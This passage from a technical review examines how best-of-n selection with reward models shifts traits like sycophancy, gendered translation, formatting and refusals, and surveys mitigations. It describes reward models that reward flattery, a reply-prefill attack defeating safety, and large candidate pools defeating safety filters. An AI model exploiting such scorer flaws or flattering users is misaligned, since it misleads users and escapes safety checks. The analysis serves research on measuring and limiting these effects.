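The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size. Agreeing responses scored higher on average slightly more often after challenges to an earlier answer than after suggestions.

Shapira and colleagues then split the prompts into those where the reward model scored agreement higher and those where it scored correction higher, and ran best-of-n on responses from a separate Llama 3 model that was not instructed to agree or disagree. As n increased, the share of selected answers that agreed with the user rose on the first group and fell on the second. The reward model's preference, measured on one model's responses, therefore predicted the direction of the shift in another's, as the covariance formula for best-of-n would suggest.

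This result helps explain the earlier one, because if a scorer favours correction on most prompts but agreement on a substantial minority, selection can lower average sycophancy while making it worse for some users. Sharma and colleagues did not split their prompts this way, so it remains a conjecture that their averages hide such a pattern.

The instructions to agree may have produced warmer or more confident writing as well as agreement, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone, so it is hard to say what the reward models were responding to. This matters less for predicting the direction of a shift if agreement and warmth also go together in ordinary samples. Some prompts also contain no false belief to correct. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so agreeing is hardly a failure.

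### Gendered forms in reranked translations

After auditing translation metrics, Zaranis and colleagues tested reranking. They used TowerInstruct, an open translation model, to translate English sentences that don't specify a person's gender into six languages with grammatical gender. For each sentence, they sampled 50 translations and kept the one with the highest score from a version of the QE metric CometKiwi. They checked whether that translation contained words found only in the feminine or only in the masculine reference translation.

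The first results column shows the rate of feminine matches minus the rate of masculine matches. The other two columns show COMET quality scores against each reference.

| Method | Feminine minus masculine | COMET, feminine reference | COMET, masculine reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | −45.67 | 86.73 | 88.45 |
| Reranking with CometKiwi 22 | −46.84 | 87.66 | 89.39 |
| Reranking with CometKiwi 23 XXL | −43.47 | 87.46 | 89.11 |

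Reranking with one metric widened the gap between masculine and feminine forms by 1.2 points, and reranking with the other narrowed it by 2.2. If every translation used exactly one of the two forms, the masculine share would be 72.8% with greedy decoding, 73.4% with the first metric and 71.7% with the second. The gap in the greedy translations is 20 to 40 times as large as these changes, which could be partly due to chance.

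The size of the effect is not surprising. For many sentences, the model may have used the masculine in nearly every sample, which leaves a metric few alternatives to choose from. For the other sentences, differences in accuracy and fluency probably affect the ranking more than a word ending does.

The direction is harder to explain. In Zaranis and colleagues' audit of sentences with unstated gender, the case tested here, CometKiwi 23 XXL favoured masculine forms more strongly than CometKiwi 22 did. From that audit alone, one would have expected CometKiwi 23 XXL to widen the gap more. Zaranis and colleagues nevertheless present it as the less biased of the two metrics, because it handles stated gender well.

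The greedy baseline may explain part of this, since single samples were probably less masculine than the greedy translations. If the gap for single samples was −40, for instance, both metrics shifted the translations towards masculine forms. Zaranis and colleagues could calculate the shift from the base distribution by applying the same word check to all 50 candidates they already have.

The translations may also have improved by less than the table suggests, because selecting with CometKiwi probably inflates scores from the closely related COMET.

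### Lists, bold text and what they displace

Formatting is easy to count, so it is a good test of how strongly selection acts on a known preference. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, trained deliberately biased reward models. They took a preference dataset with no bold text or lists and added pairs in which the formatted version of a response beat the plain one. Pairs favouring bold text made up 0.7% of the dataset and pairs favouring lists 1.4%. The resulting reward model preferred the bold version in 83% of matched pairs and the list version in 80%.

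They then used the reward model trained with the added pairs to select the best of n responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. As n grew, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model trained without the added pairs, although in matched pairs that model had only a slight preference for bold text and almost none for lists.

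These shifts are smaller than expected from the audit. If the scorer had ranked a random response with bold text above a random one without it 83% of the time, and 43% of responses to each prompt had contained bold text, choosing the higher-scoring of two responses would have raised that share by 16 points. The measured share rose by only 9 points over the whole range of n. Differences in content probably weaken the preference, and some prompts may produce bold text in nearly every sample or almost none.

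Training shifted formatting much further. Zhang and colleagues used the same biased reward model to train another Llama 3 model through reinforcement learning with PPO, which raised the share of responses containing bold text from 0.37% to 22.7%. Selecting among outputs from the model before training would require at least 70 candidates per prompt to reach that share, even if the selector always preferred bold text.

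A preference for lists can change which values users see, even if list formatting is unrelated to the values a response expresses. Suppose a model refuses a doubtful request in 30% of samples, always in a plain sentence. It complies with a list in 40% and without one in 30%. The scorer ranks responses with lists first and picks at random among ties, regardless of whether they are refusals. With best-of-4 selection, none of the four candidates contains a list 13% of the time, and half of those cases return a refusal. Selection therefore reduces refusals from 30% to 6%.

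Formatting can also weaken an intended shift even when it is unrelated to the trait. Suppose a scorer adds one point to any answer that corrects a user's mistake, half of all samples contain the correction, and scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-16 then returns an answer with the correction 86% of the time. If the scorer also responds strongly to formatting, so that the standard deviation grows to 2, the figure drops to 71%. The bonus is unchanged, but formatting now has more influence on which answer is selected.

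Zhang and colleagues found cases in which formatting reversed a judgement of content. GPT-4 ranked one solution to a geometry problem above another because it was more rigorous, but reversed the ranking after they added bold text to the weaker solution. In another case, adding bold text and a numbered list to a list-like answer about the end of the world moved it above an answer with more depth. These are chosen examples, so they don't show how often such reversals happen.

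### Fewer harmful answers, and how the gain can reverse

Developers often want selection to change a trait, and the clearest example is reducing harmful answers. *Saffron-1* (2025) tested four methods of selecting an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's responses to harmful requests, using the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to score possible responses. The methods were best-of-n, two existing search methods that score partial responses, and a new method introduced in the paper. All four lowered the share of successful attacks compared with no defence.

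The new method did best. One attack starts the model's reply for it, so that the model continues as if it had already agreed to help. Without a defence, this attack succeeded on 90% of the requests in one test set, and the new method cut the rate to 41%. The remaining successes show how much an intended shift still depends on the model and the scorer. The new method searches among partial responses, so the 41% figure is not an estimate for best-of-n.

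Selection can also undo some of the protection that a safety scorer provides. Developers often use a safety scorer to reject unsafe candidates and a separate reward model to choose the best of the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study what happens when the safety scorer makes occasional mistakes. An unsafe answer that it misses is ranked by reward alone, and may score highly because it gives the user exactly what they asked for.

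Suppose 10% of a model's samples are unsafe and the filter catches 95% of them while passing every safe answer. Then 0.5% of all samples are unsafe and accepted, and picking at random among the accepted samples would return an unsafe answer about 0.6% of the time. The table shows how often the combined system returns an unsafe answer if the reward model ranks the accepted unsafe answers above all the safe ones.

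| Candidates | Unsafe answers returned |
|---|---|
| 1, no filter | 10% |
| 4 | 2% |
| 16 | 8% |
| 64 | 27% |
| 138 | 50% |

With 22 or more candidates, the filtered system is less safe than a single unfiltered sample. Someone who tested it with four candidates would see only a large improvement.

This is the worst case, since a reward model will rarely prefer every unsafe answer to every safe one. But Wachi and colleagues prove that a much weaker condition is enough to make the chance of returning an unsafe answer approach 100% as the pool grows, however rarely the filter makes a mistake. Unsafe answers only have to be more common than safe ones at the very highest rewards, by a margin that keeps growing as the reward threshold rises. A filter's average accuracy therefore does not show how safe the system will be with a large pool.

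In experiments with language models, Wachi and colleagues separated two reasons why larger pools might return more unsafe answers. A larger pool is more likely to contain an unsafe answer that passes the filter, and once one passes, it may also be more likely to outrank every safe candidate. They found that the second probability rose with the number of candidates and accounted for the increase in unsafe answers. They saw the same pattern with another safety filter. The rise occurred even though a larger pool also contains more safe candidates, which would make it harder for an unsafe answer to win if both kinds had similar rewards.

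### Political stance and other unlabelled traits

None of these selection experiments labelled outputs for political stance, religious or secular values, or stereotypes about nationality. Audits show that some reward models are biased on such questions, but the size of a shift also depends on how much the language model's answers vary. If a scorer ranked left-leaning answers above right-leaning ones 60% of the time, best-of-2 would raise the share of left-leaning answers from 50% to 55% in an evenly split model, but only from 95% to about 96% in a model that already gave mostly left-leaning answers.

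With the pool estimator, a direct test would require fairly little sampling and labeling. A researcher could take 150 contested questions, draw 64 answers to each, and label the stance of all 9,600 answers. If the true shift varied between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, this would estimate the average shift under best-of-4 to within about 2 points. The same labels would work for any number of scorers, since only the ranking of the answers changes.

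Labelling the answers would be the difficult part. A classifier could label most of them, but people would have to check a sample, and readers with different politics may disagree about whether an answer takes a side.

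## Methods for limiting the shift

To keep the benefits of selection without its side effects, a developer can select less aggressively, favour candidates that resemble the others, give less weight to the scores of unusual candidates, or correct the scorer. Most published methods target overoptimization, so they aim to protect true reward and may leave a value shift in place.

### Selecting less hard

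The simplest method is to draw fewer candidates. The invented curve of true reward in the section on simulated judges peaks at best-of-150, and best-of-16 gives 90% of that peak gain. Drawing 16 candidates instead of 150 also lowers the largest possible shift in any trait from 96 points to 78. However, a smaller pool can shift some traits more. The invented hedging trait, for example, shifts more with three candidates than with six.

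Soft best-of-n keeps the pool and weakens the selection. It draws the winner at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores:

P(keep yᵢ) = exp(λ × rᵢ) / [exp(λ × r₁) + … + exp(λ × rₙ)]

When λ is 0, the method is equally likely to pick any candidate, so the outputs follow the base distribution. When λ is very large, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. The table applies the formula to the invented pool of translations of "O iyi bir doktor", in which the reward model scored the two "he" sentences 0.5 each, the "she" sentence 0.6 and the "they" sentence 0.9.

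| λ | He | She | They |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 37% | 22% | 41% |
| 5 | 18% | 15% | 67% |
| 10 | 3% | 5% | 92% |

If the base distribution is also 50% "he", 25% "she" and 25% "they", these shares hold for very large pools too. With λ = 5 and a thousand candidates, the method still returns "they" about 67% of the time, whereas best-of-n would almost always return it. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) draws the same contrast between best-of-n and its own method, QAlign. More computation brings QAlign's outputs closer to a fixed target distribution, while a larger n makes best-of-n's selection stronger.

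*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that the number of samples needed to reach the target grows exponentially with the length of the text. Selecting one token at a time takes far fewer samples, but the reward model then has to score every step.

Weaker selection also reduces the intended shift. If a scorer lowers the rate of harmful answers but raises the rate of needless refusals, reducing λ will usually shrink both effects, not just the increase in refusals.

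### Finding the right strength

Khalaf and colleagues call it *hedging* to limit how far selection relies on the proxy reward. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the setting at which the average true reward stops rising. A developer first collects responses with both a proxy reward and a true reward, then replaces each proxy reward with its quantile u. If t(u) is the average true reward at quantile u, best-of-n earns

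∫ t(u) × n uⁿ⁻¹ du

on average, with u running from 0 to 1. At the peak, the slope of this expression with respect to n is zero:

∫ t(u) × (1 + n log u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The equation's only unknown is n, so standard numerical methods solve it quickly. For soft best-of-n, the corresponding condition is that true reward and proxy quantile have zero covariance among the selected responses. Until the covariance reaches zero, slightly stronger selection raises the true reward.

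For example, if the true reward follows the same curve as the hedging trait, t(u) = 3.6u²(1 − u), then best-of-n has an expected true reward of 3.6n / ((n + 2)(n + 3)), which peaks at n = √6 ≈ 2.45. HedgeTune would find this value and round it to 2.

The main difficulty is obtaining the calibration data. Khalaf and colleagues suggest taking the true rewards from a judge model or from a reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. If that model shares an error with the proxy, the error will count as true reward and HedgeTune will choose a setting that is too strong. A developer who has only preference comparisons can still try several settings and keep the one that does best.

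Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-n on an artificial example where the proxy was wrong only about its top-scoring responses. With the best λ, it gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once the pool reached roughly 50 candidates, even when the proxy was wrong about only the top 5%. They also tested it with small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model. There, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the peak true reward and avoided the later decline.

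HedgeTune relies on the theorem that true reward has at most one turning point, which, as an earlier section showed, does not hold for every curve. Even a single turning point can be a minimum, where true reward stops falling and begins to rise. Developers can guard against both problems by using the pool estimator from the previous section to estimate the whole curve from the same data and plotting it.

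Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which sets the pool size to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. Averaged over pool sizes, a response at quantile u gets the weight (1 + μu) × exp(μ(u − 1)), which is close to the exponential weights of ideal reinforcement learning. When proxy rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 and both methods earn the same average proxy reward, the two distributions are at most 0.007 nats apart. A developer could therefore use Best-of-Poisson to preview roughly how training would shift a trait. However, a gap of 0.007 nats still allows the trait's frequency to differ by up to 6 percentage points, and real training departs further from the ideal.

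### Staying close to the other samples

*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) combines best-of-n with MBR decoding. The method, MBR-BoN, gives each candidate its reward plus a bonus for resembling the rest of the pool:

score of h = r(x, h) + β × (1/n) × [u(y₁, h) + … + u(yₙ, h)]

Here u measures similarity and β sets the size of the bonus. When β is 0, the method is best-of-n, and when β is very large, it is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. A response that scores well because of a quirk in the reward model is often unusual, so it gets a small bonus.

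Suppose a user states a false belief and the developer samples five answers. Three mildly agree, one corrects the user, and one praises the user at length, which the reward model overrates. The mild answers have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, 0.5 to the correction and 0.2 to the praise. The correction has a similarity of 0.2 to the praise. Including each answer's similarity of 1 to itself, the average similarities are 0.70 for a mild answer, 0.54 for the correction and 0.36 for the praise. The table shows the total scores.

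| β | Lavish praise | Correction | Mild agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.34 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.88 | 2.00 |

With no bonus, the method returns the praise, which exploits the scorer. With β = 2, it returns mild agreement, because most of the samples agree. It returns the correction only when β is between 0.83 and 1.25, and a developer would not know this range in advance.

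As β grows, a similarity bonus therefore replaces the shift towards the scorer's preferences with a shift towards the most typical answer, rather than restoring the base distribution. This causes the loss of minority views described in an earlier section. The bonus also treats an excellent unusual answer the same as one that exploits the scorer. Returning a diverse set of outputs would keep the correction visible, but the developer would have to show users more than one answer.

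As in MBR decoding, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the pool size, so 512 candidates form 130,816 pairs. Whether this is practical depends on the similarity measure. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider it impractical even for pools of moderate size. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses an embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers once. Each comparison then needs only simple arithmetic, which takes little compute compared with generating 512 answers.

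The same paper includes a baseline that controls only answer length. This is a useful check because a similarity bonus might help mainly by rejecting unusually long answers, in which case a length penalty would achieve the same effect with less computation.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues lower the score of any response that looks unfamiliar to the reward model. They call this *caution* because it reverses *curiosity*, a technique that rewards a learning system for exploring situations it predicts badly. Caution is a form of *pessimism*, which means using a low estimate of a response's reward when the reward is uncertain.

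One method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations at one layer, using ordinary responses from the language model. The network predicts less accurately for responses unlike those it trained on, so its squared error measures how unfamiliar a response is. The selector subtracts a multiple of this error from each candidate's reward and keeps the candidate with the highest result. Training the network requires prompts but no human labels, and computing the penalty takes about as much computation as computing the reward.

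In the experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 512 answers per question, and a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model scored them. The prediction network trained only on answers to GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. MATH-500 contains competition problems, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning.

| Test | Reward only, best n | Reward only, n = 512 | Penalty only, n = 512 | Both, n = 512 |
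|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

At 512 candidates, adding the penalty improved results on every test. On GSM8K, using fewer candidates instead would have recovered 7.8 of the 9.6 points gained. On the other two tests, the reward model alone, with a well-chosen number of candidates, beat the combined method at 512.

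On those tests, using the penalty alone worked better than combining it with the reward, so adding this reward model made the results worse. With the penalty alone, the selector picked the most predictable answer. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example, a wrong answer without the required final line ranked first of 1,000 by reward, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a correct and properly formatted answer moved from 976th to first.

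In Yu and colleagues' tests on GSM8K with 512 candidates, caution, whose network predicts the reward model's activations, reached 81% accuracy. When the network predicted the outputs of a random network instead, accuracy never exceeded 75%. A network that predicted the activations more accurately did slightly worse as a selector, probably because it also predicted them well for unusual responses.

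Yu and colleagues expect the method to work on safety and alignment tasks, but they tested it only on reasoning. A penalty on unfamiliar responses could suppress a minority view, just as a similarity bonus could. For example, if a model nearly always agrees with users, its rare corrections may be among its least predictable answers.

### Adapting to each prompt's scores

Huang and colleagues proposed a different form of pessimism. Their algorithm gives each response a weight that grows in proportion to its reward, whereas the weight in soft best-of-n grows exponentially. This limits the influence of the highest scores, but it can also fail to take full advantage of an accurate scorer.

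Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose between these two kinds of weight separately for each prompt. They scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and look at how the best scores in the pool are spread. If r₍₁₎ is the highest reward, r₍₂₎ the next and so on, and K is about the square root of n, they compute

κ = (1/K) × sum over i = 1, …, K of log[(1 − r₍K₊₁₎) / (1 − r₍ᵢ₎)]

This is a version of the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values. A large κ means that many candidates crowd close to the maximum score, which Hsu and colleagues call a heavy tail. (Earlier sections used "heavy-tailed" for errors that are occasionally enormous, which bounded scores cannot have.) The method then sets

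α = 1 + κ / (κ + κ₀)
weight of yᵢ = [1 + (α − 1) × rᵢ / λ]^(1 / (α − 1))

and draws one candidate at random in proportion to its weight. The constant κ₀ is the median κ over many prompts. As α approaches 1, the weights become exponential. When α is 2, they are linear.

When λ = 0.1 and the weights are nearly exponential, a candidate that scores 1 is about 150 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.5. It is 2.9 times as likely with α = 1.5, and only 1.8 times with α = 2. The method sets α according to the pool. For example, if the best four of sixteen candidates fall short of the maximum score by 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20, and the fifth by 0.40, then κ is 1.39. With κ₀ = 0.1, the method sets α to 1.93, so it selects only weakly.

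The argument for this rule is that when many candidates score near the maximum, exponential weights move the outputs far from the base distribution for little extra reward. When few candidates score high, linear weights seldom pick them, so the method has to favor high scores more strongly to benefit from the pool.

Hsu and colleagues tested three language models and four reward models on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, with up to 1,024 candidates. They also ran a simulated-judge experiment on general instructions. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically overoptimized as the pool grew, and the linear weights stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher true reward than the linear weights without overoptimizing.

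The estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than about 50 candidates, so the method suits large pools better than the small ones that many developers use. Hsu and colleagues also warn that the estimate can be inaccurate when the scores have several peaks. This could be a problem on contested questions, where a reward model's scores for each stance may cluster around a different level.

### Choosing at random from the top

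Sriraman and Block, who defend best-of-n in the dispute over whether it is optimal, also offer a simple fix for its decline. The selector ranks the n candidates by score and picks one at random from the top n/M, rounded up. With 64 candidates and M = 4, it picks from the top 16.

In their analysis, the scorer's errors can lower the win rate of best-of-n in proportion to n. Here the factor stays near M, however large the pool. Leaving out constants, the selected outputs fall short of a chosen target distribution by at most

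(share of the target that needs weights above M) + M × (scorer's pairwise error) + 1/n

Only the last term depends on n, and it shrinks as n grows, so a larger pool never worsens the guarantee. The developer still has to choose M. If M is too small, good answers remain rare, and if it is too large, the scorer's errors dominate. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice when developers can tune n and do not need this protection.

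With a large pool, the method approximates a random draw from the top 1/M of the base distribution, so the value shift settles at a fixed level. Both invented traits from the mathematics section have a base rate of 30%:

| Method | First trait | Hedging trait |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 48% | 34% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 60% | 0.4% |
| Random choice from the top quarter, large pool | 52% | 31% |

The hedging trait barely changes, because responses in the top quarter hedge about as often as single samples do. The first trait still rises by 22 points. With M = 4, this method can shift other traits more than best-of-4 does. If a trait appears in every response in the top quarter and nowhere else, this method raises it from 25% to 100%, while best-of-4 raises it to 68%.

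### Penalising a named trait

If a developer knows which trait to protect, the selector can penalise it directly. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, did this for feedback sycophancy. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations, to tell sycophantic answers from other answers. The new score is

corrected reward = reward − c × sycophancy score

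To set c, they generated 32 responses to each poem in a set and compared how much the reward and sycophancy scores varied. They chose c so that a response one standard deviation more sycophantic than average loses 0.75 standard deviations of reward.

Papadatos and Freedman then asked the language model OpenChat-3.5 to comment on 300 poems. For each poem, the user expressed no opinion, claimed to like it or claimed to dislike it. GPT-4, rather than the probe, judged which comments were more positive. They counted how often the comments were more positive when the user claimed to like the poem than when the user expressed no opinion, and subtracted how often they were more positive when the user claimed to dislike it. As n rose to 32, this gap grew with the original reward model and shrank with the corrected reward.

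A penalty can reverse a value shift under best-of-n, but one that is too large pushes the trait below its base rate and lowers quality. Suppose reward and sycophancy both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.2. The table shows the average winner among sixteen candidates, in standard deviations above the average single sample.

| Penalty | Sycophancy of the winner | Original reward of the winner |
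|---|---|---|
| None | +0.35 | 1.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 1.73 |
| 0.75 | −0.86 | 1.34 |

A penalty of 0.2 removes the shift with almost no loss of reward. The larger penalty makes the selected answers much less sycophantic than single samples, but loses about a quarter of the gain in reward. That may be worthwhile when the base model is already too sycophantic, since removing the shift doesn't reduce the base model's own rate of sycophancy.

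Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest sufficient penalty for reinforcement learning. Let m₁ be the average training weight, exp(β × r), among responses that agree with the user's false belief, and m₀ the average among those that do not. Here β is again the strength of the training. The smallest penalty on agreement that stops its rate from rising is

max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀))

One method subtracts a penalty from the reward of every agreeing response. The penalty is just large enough to give agreeing and correcting responses the same average weight, which keeps agreement at its base rate. If correcting responses already have the higher average weight, the penalty is zero. Among all the distributions that keep agreement from rising, the resulting one is closest in KL divergence to what training would otherwise have produced.

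This penalty depends on how the rewards are spread as well as on their averages. Suppose every correction scores 1, while half of the agreeing responses score 0 and half score 2. The averages are equal, but with β = 1 the penalty is 0.43, because the exponential gives more weight to the high-scoring half. The formula also applies to soft best-of-n with a large pool, which uses the same weights. Ordinary best-of-n would need its own penalty, which a developer could find by trial on labelled samples.

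Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction. They note that a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so they also propose a single penalty for all prompts. The single penalty keeps agreement from rising on average, but agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

### What a trait penalty has to detect

A penalty on agreement requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which Shapira and colleagues point out is difficult. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a neutral answer can look much like mild endorsement. Their penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so the system must also recognise false beliefs, or it will discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

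Selection can also favor flattery that the detector misses. Suppose half of all samples flatter the user and the detector misses one in ten of these, so 5% of samples contain undetected flattery. Suppose also that the penalty puts every detected case at the bottom of the ranking, and that the reward model ranks the undetected cases above all the honest answers. Best-of-4 then returns a flattering answer 23% of the time, best-of-16 56% and best-of-64 96%. With 14 or more candidates, the system flatters the user more often than a single sample would. This is the worst case, but it has the same cause as the failure of safety filters in the previous section.

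A larger penalty cannot help with answers that the detector misses. For those, the developer needs a better detector, a smaller pool, or several detectors that make different mistakes. Using several detectors can cancel some of their individual errors, much as combining translation metrics does. Papadatos and Freedman add that probes can be brittle and that theirs needs access to the reward model's activations, which many companies do not provide.

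### Editing the scorer

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) removes a reward model's reliance on several known attributes without retraining the model. A typical reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers and computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. The method changes only the weights.

It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. An encoder first learns to measure each of them from h, using natural differences between responses and, for all but hedging, rewrites that deliberately change one attribute. For each attribute, the method then finds the direction C in which h tends to move as the attribute increases, and reduces the reward weights w along that direction:

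new w = w − s × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

With s = 1, the new reward has no linear relationship with the measured attribute in the training data. BiasReducer picks the s that changes the scores most while lowering accuracy on held-out preference comparisons by no more than 2 percentage points. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the reward varies with them and how much each edit would change the scores. The fuller version, BiasReducer-M, combines up to four edits.

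Liu, Miao and colleagues applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter reward model and ran best-of-n with the original and edited versions on the same candidate pools. Claude Sonnet 5 rated quality from 1 to 10 and judged whether each answer was unnecessarily long. The table shows the results for BiasReducer-M.

| Language model | n | Quality, original | Quality, edited | Verbose, original | Verbose, edited |
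|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 4.84 | 4.97 | 65% | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 4.82 | 4.85 | 64% | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 4.96 | 4.97 | 65% | 59% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 16 | 4.16 | 4.39 | 70% | 57% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 64 | 4.54 | 4.58 | 72% | 57% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 256 | 4.43 | 4.49 | 74% | 62% |

The edit lowered the share of verbose answers by 6 to 15 points with no loss of quality. The comparison has no single-sample baseline, so it does not show how much of the original value shift remains. Verbosity was higher at n = 256 than at n = 64 even with the edited model. One possible reason is that removing a linear relationship across all responses does not remove a preference among the highest-scoring ones, which matter most in large pools.

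They report sycophancy only for reinforcement learning. Training with the original reward model raised the rate of sycophantic answers from 6% to 8% for Qwen and from 6% to 11% for Llama. Training with the edited reward model lowered it to 4% for Qwen and 3% for Llama. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so the differences amount to a few answers.

The method also leaves much of the original bias in some reward models. On comparisons where style and quality favor different answers, five reward models chose the better answer 33% of the time on average before editing and 51% afterwards, which is about chance level. The right edit also varied between models. Correcting only for sycophancy raised one model's accuracy on these comparisons by 11.5 points and lowered another's by 1.3.

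### Protecting quality and protecting a value

A method can fully protect average quality and still allow a large value shift. In the earlier example of a scorer with a bonus for flattery, true quality and flattery both rise with every increase in n. HedgeTune would therefore select the largest pool available, which also gives the most flattering answers.

A developer could use the same equation to protect a value by replacing the true reward with trait labels. The developer would then look for a setting that keeps the trait near an acceptable rate, rather than one that maximises it. This requires labels for every trait the developer wants to protect, and there may be no single setting that suits them all. For the two invented traits with a base rate of 30%, choosing among six candidates leaves the hedging trait unchanged but raises the other to 51%.

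Most of the tests in this section measured only average quality. Khalaf and colleagues used simulated true reward, Yu and colleagues used the share of correct answers, and Hsu and colleagues used both kinds of measure. Sriraman and Block's guarantee concerns the win rate. None of these results shows how often the selected outputs flatter users, take a political side or drop a minority view.

Papadatos and Freedman measured a value but left measuring the loss of quality to later work. Liu, Miao and colleagues measured quality and verbosity together under best-of-n, but verbosity is easier to detect than a stance.
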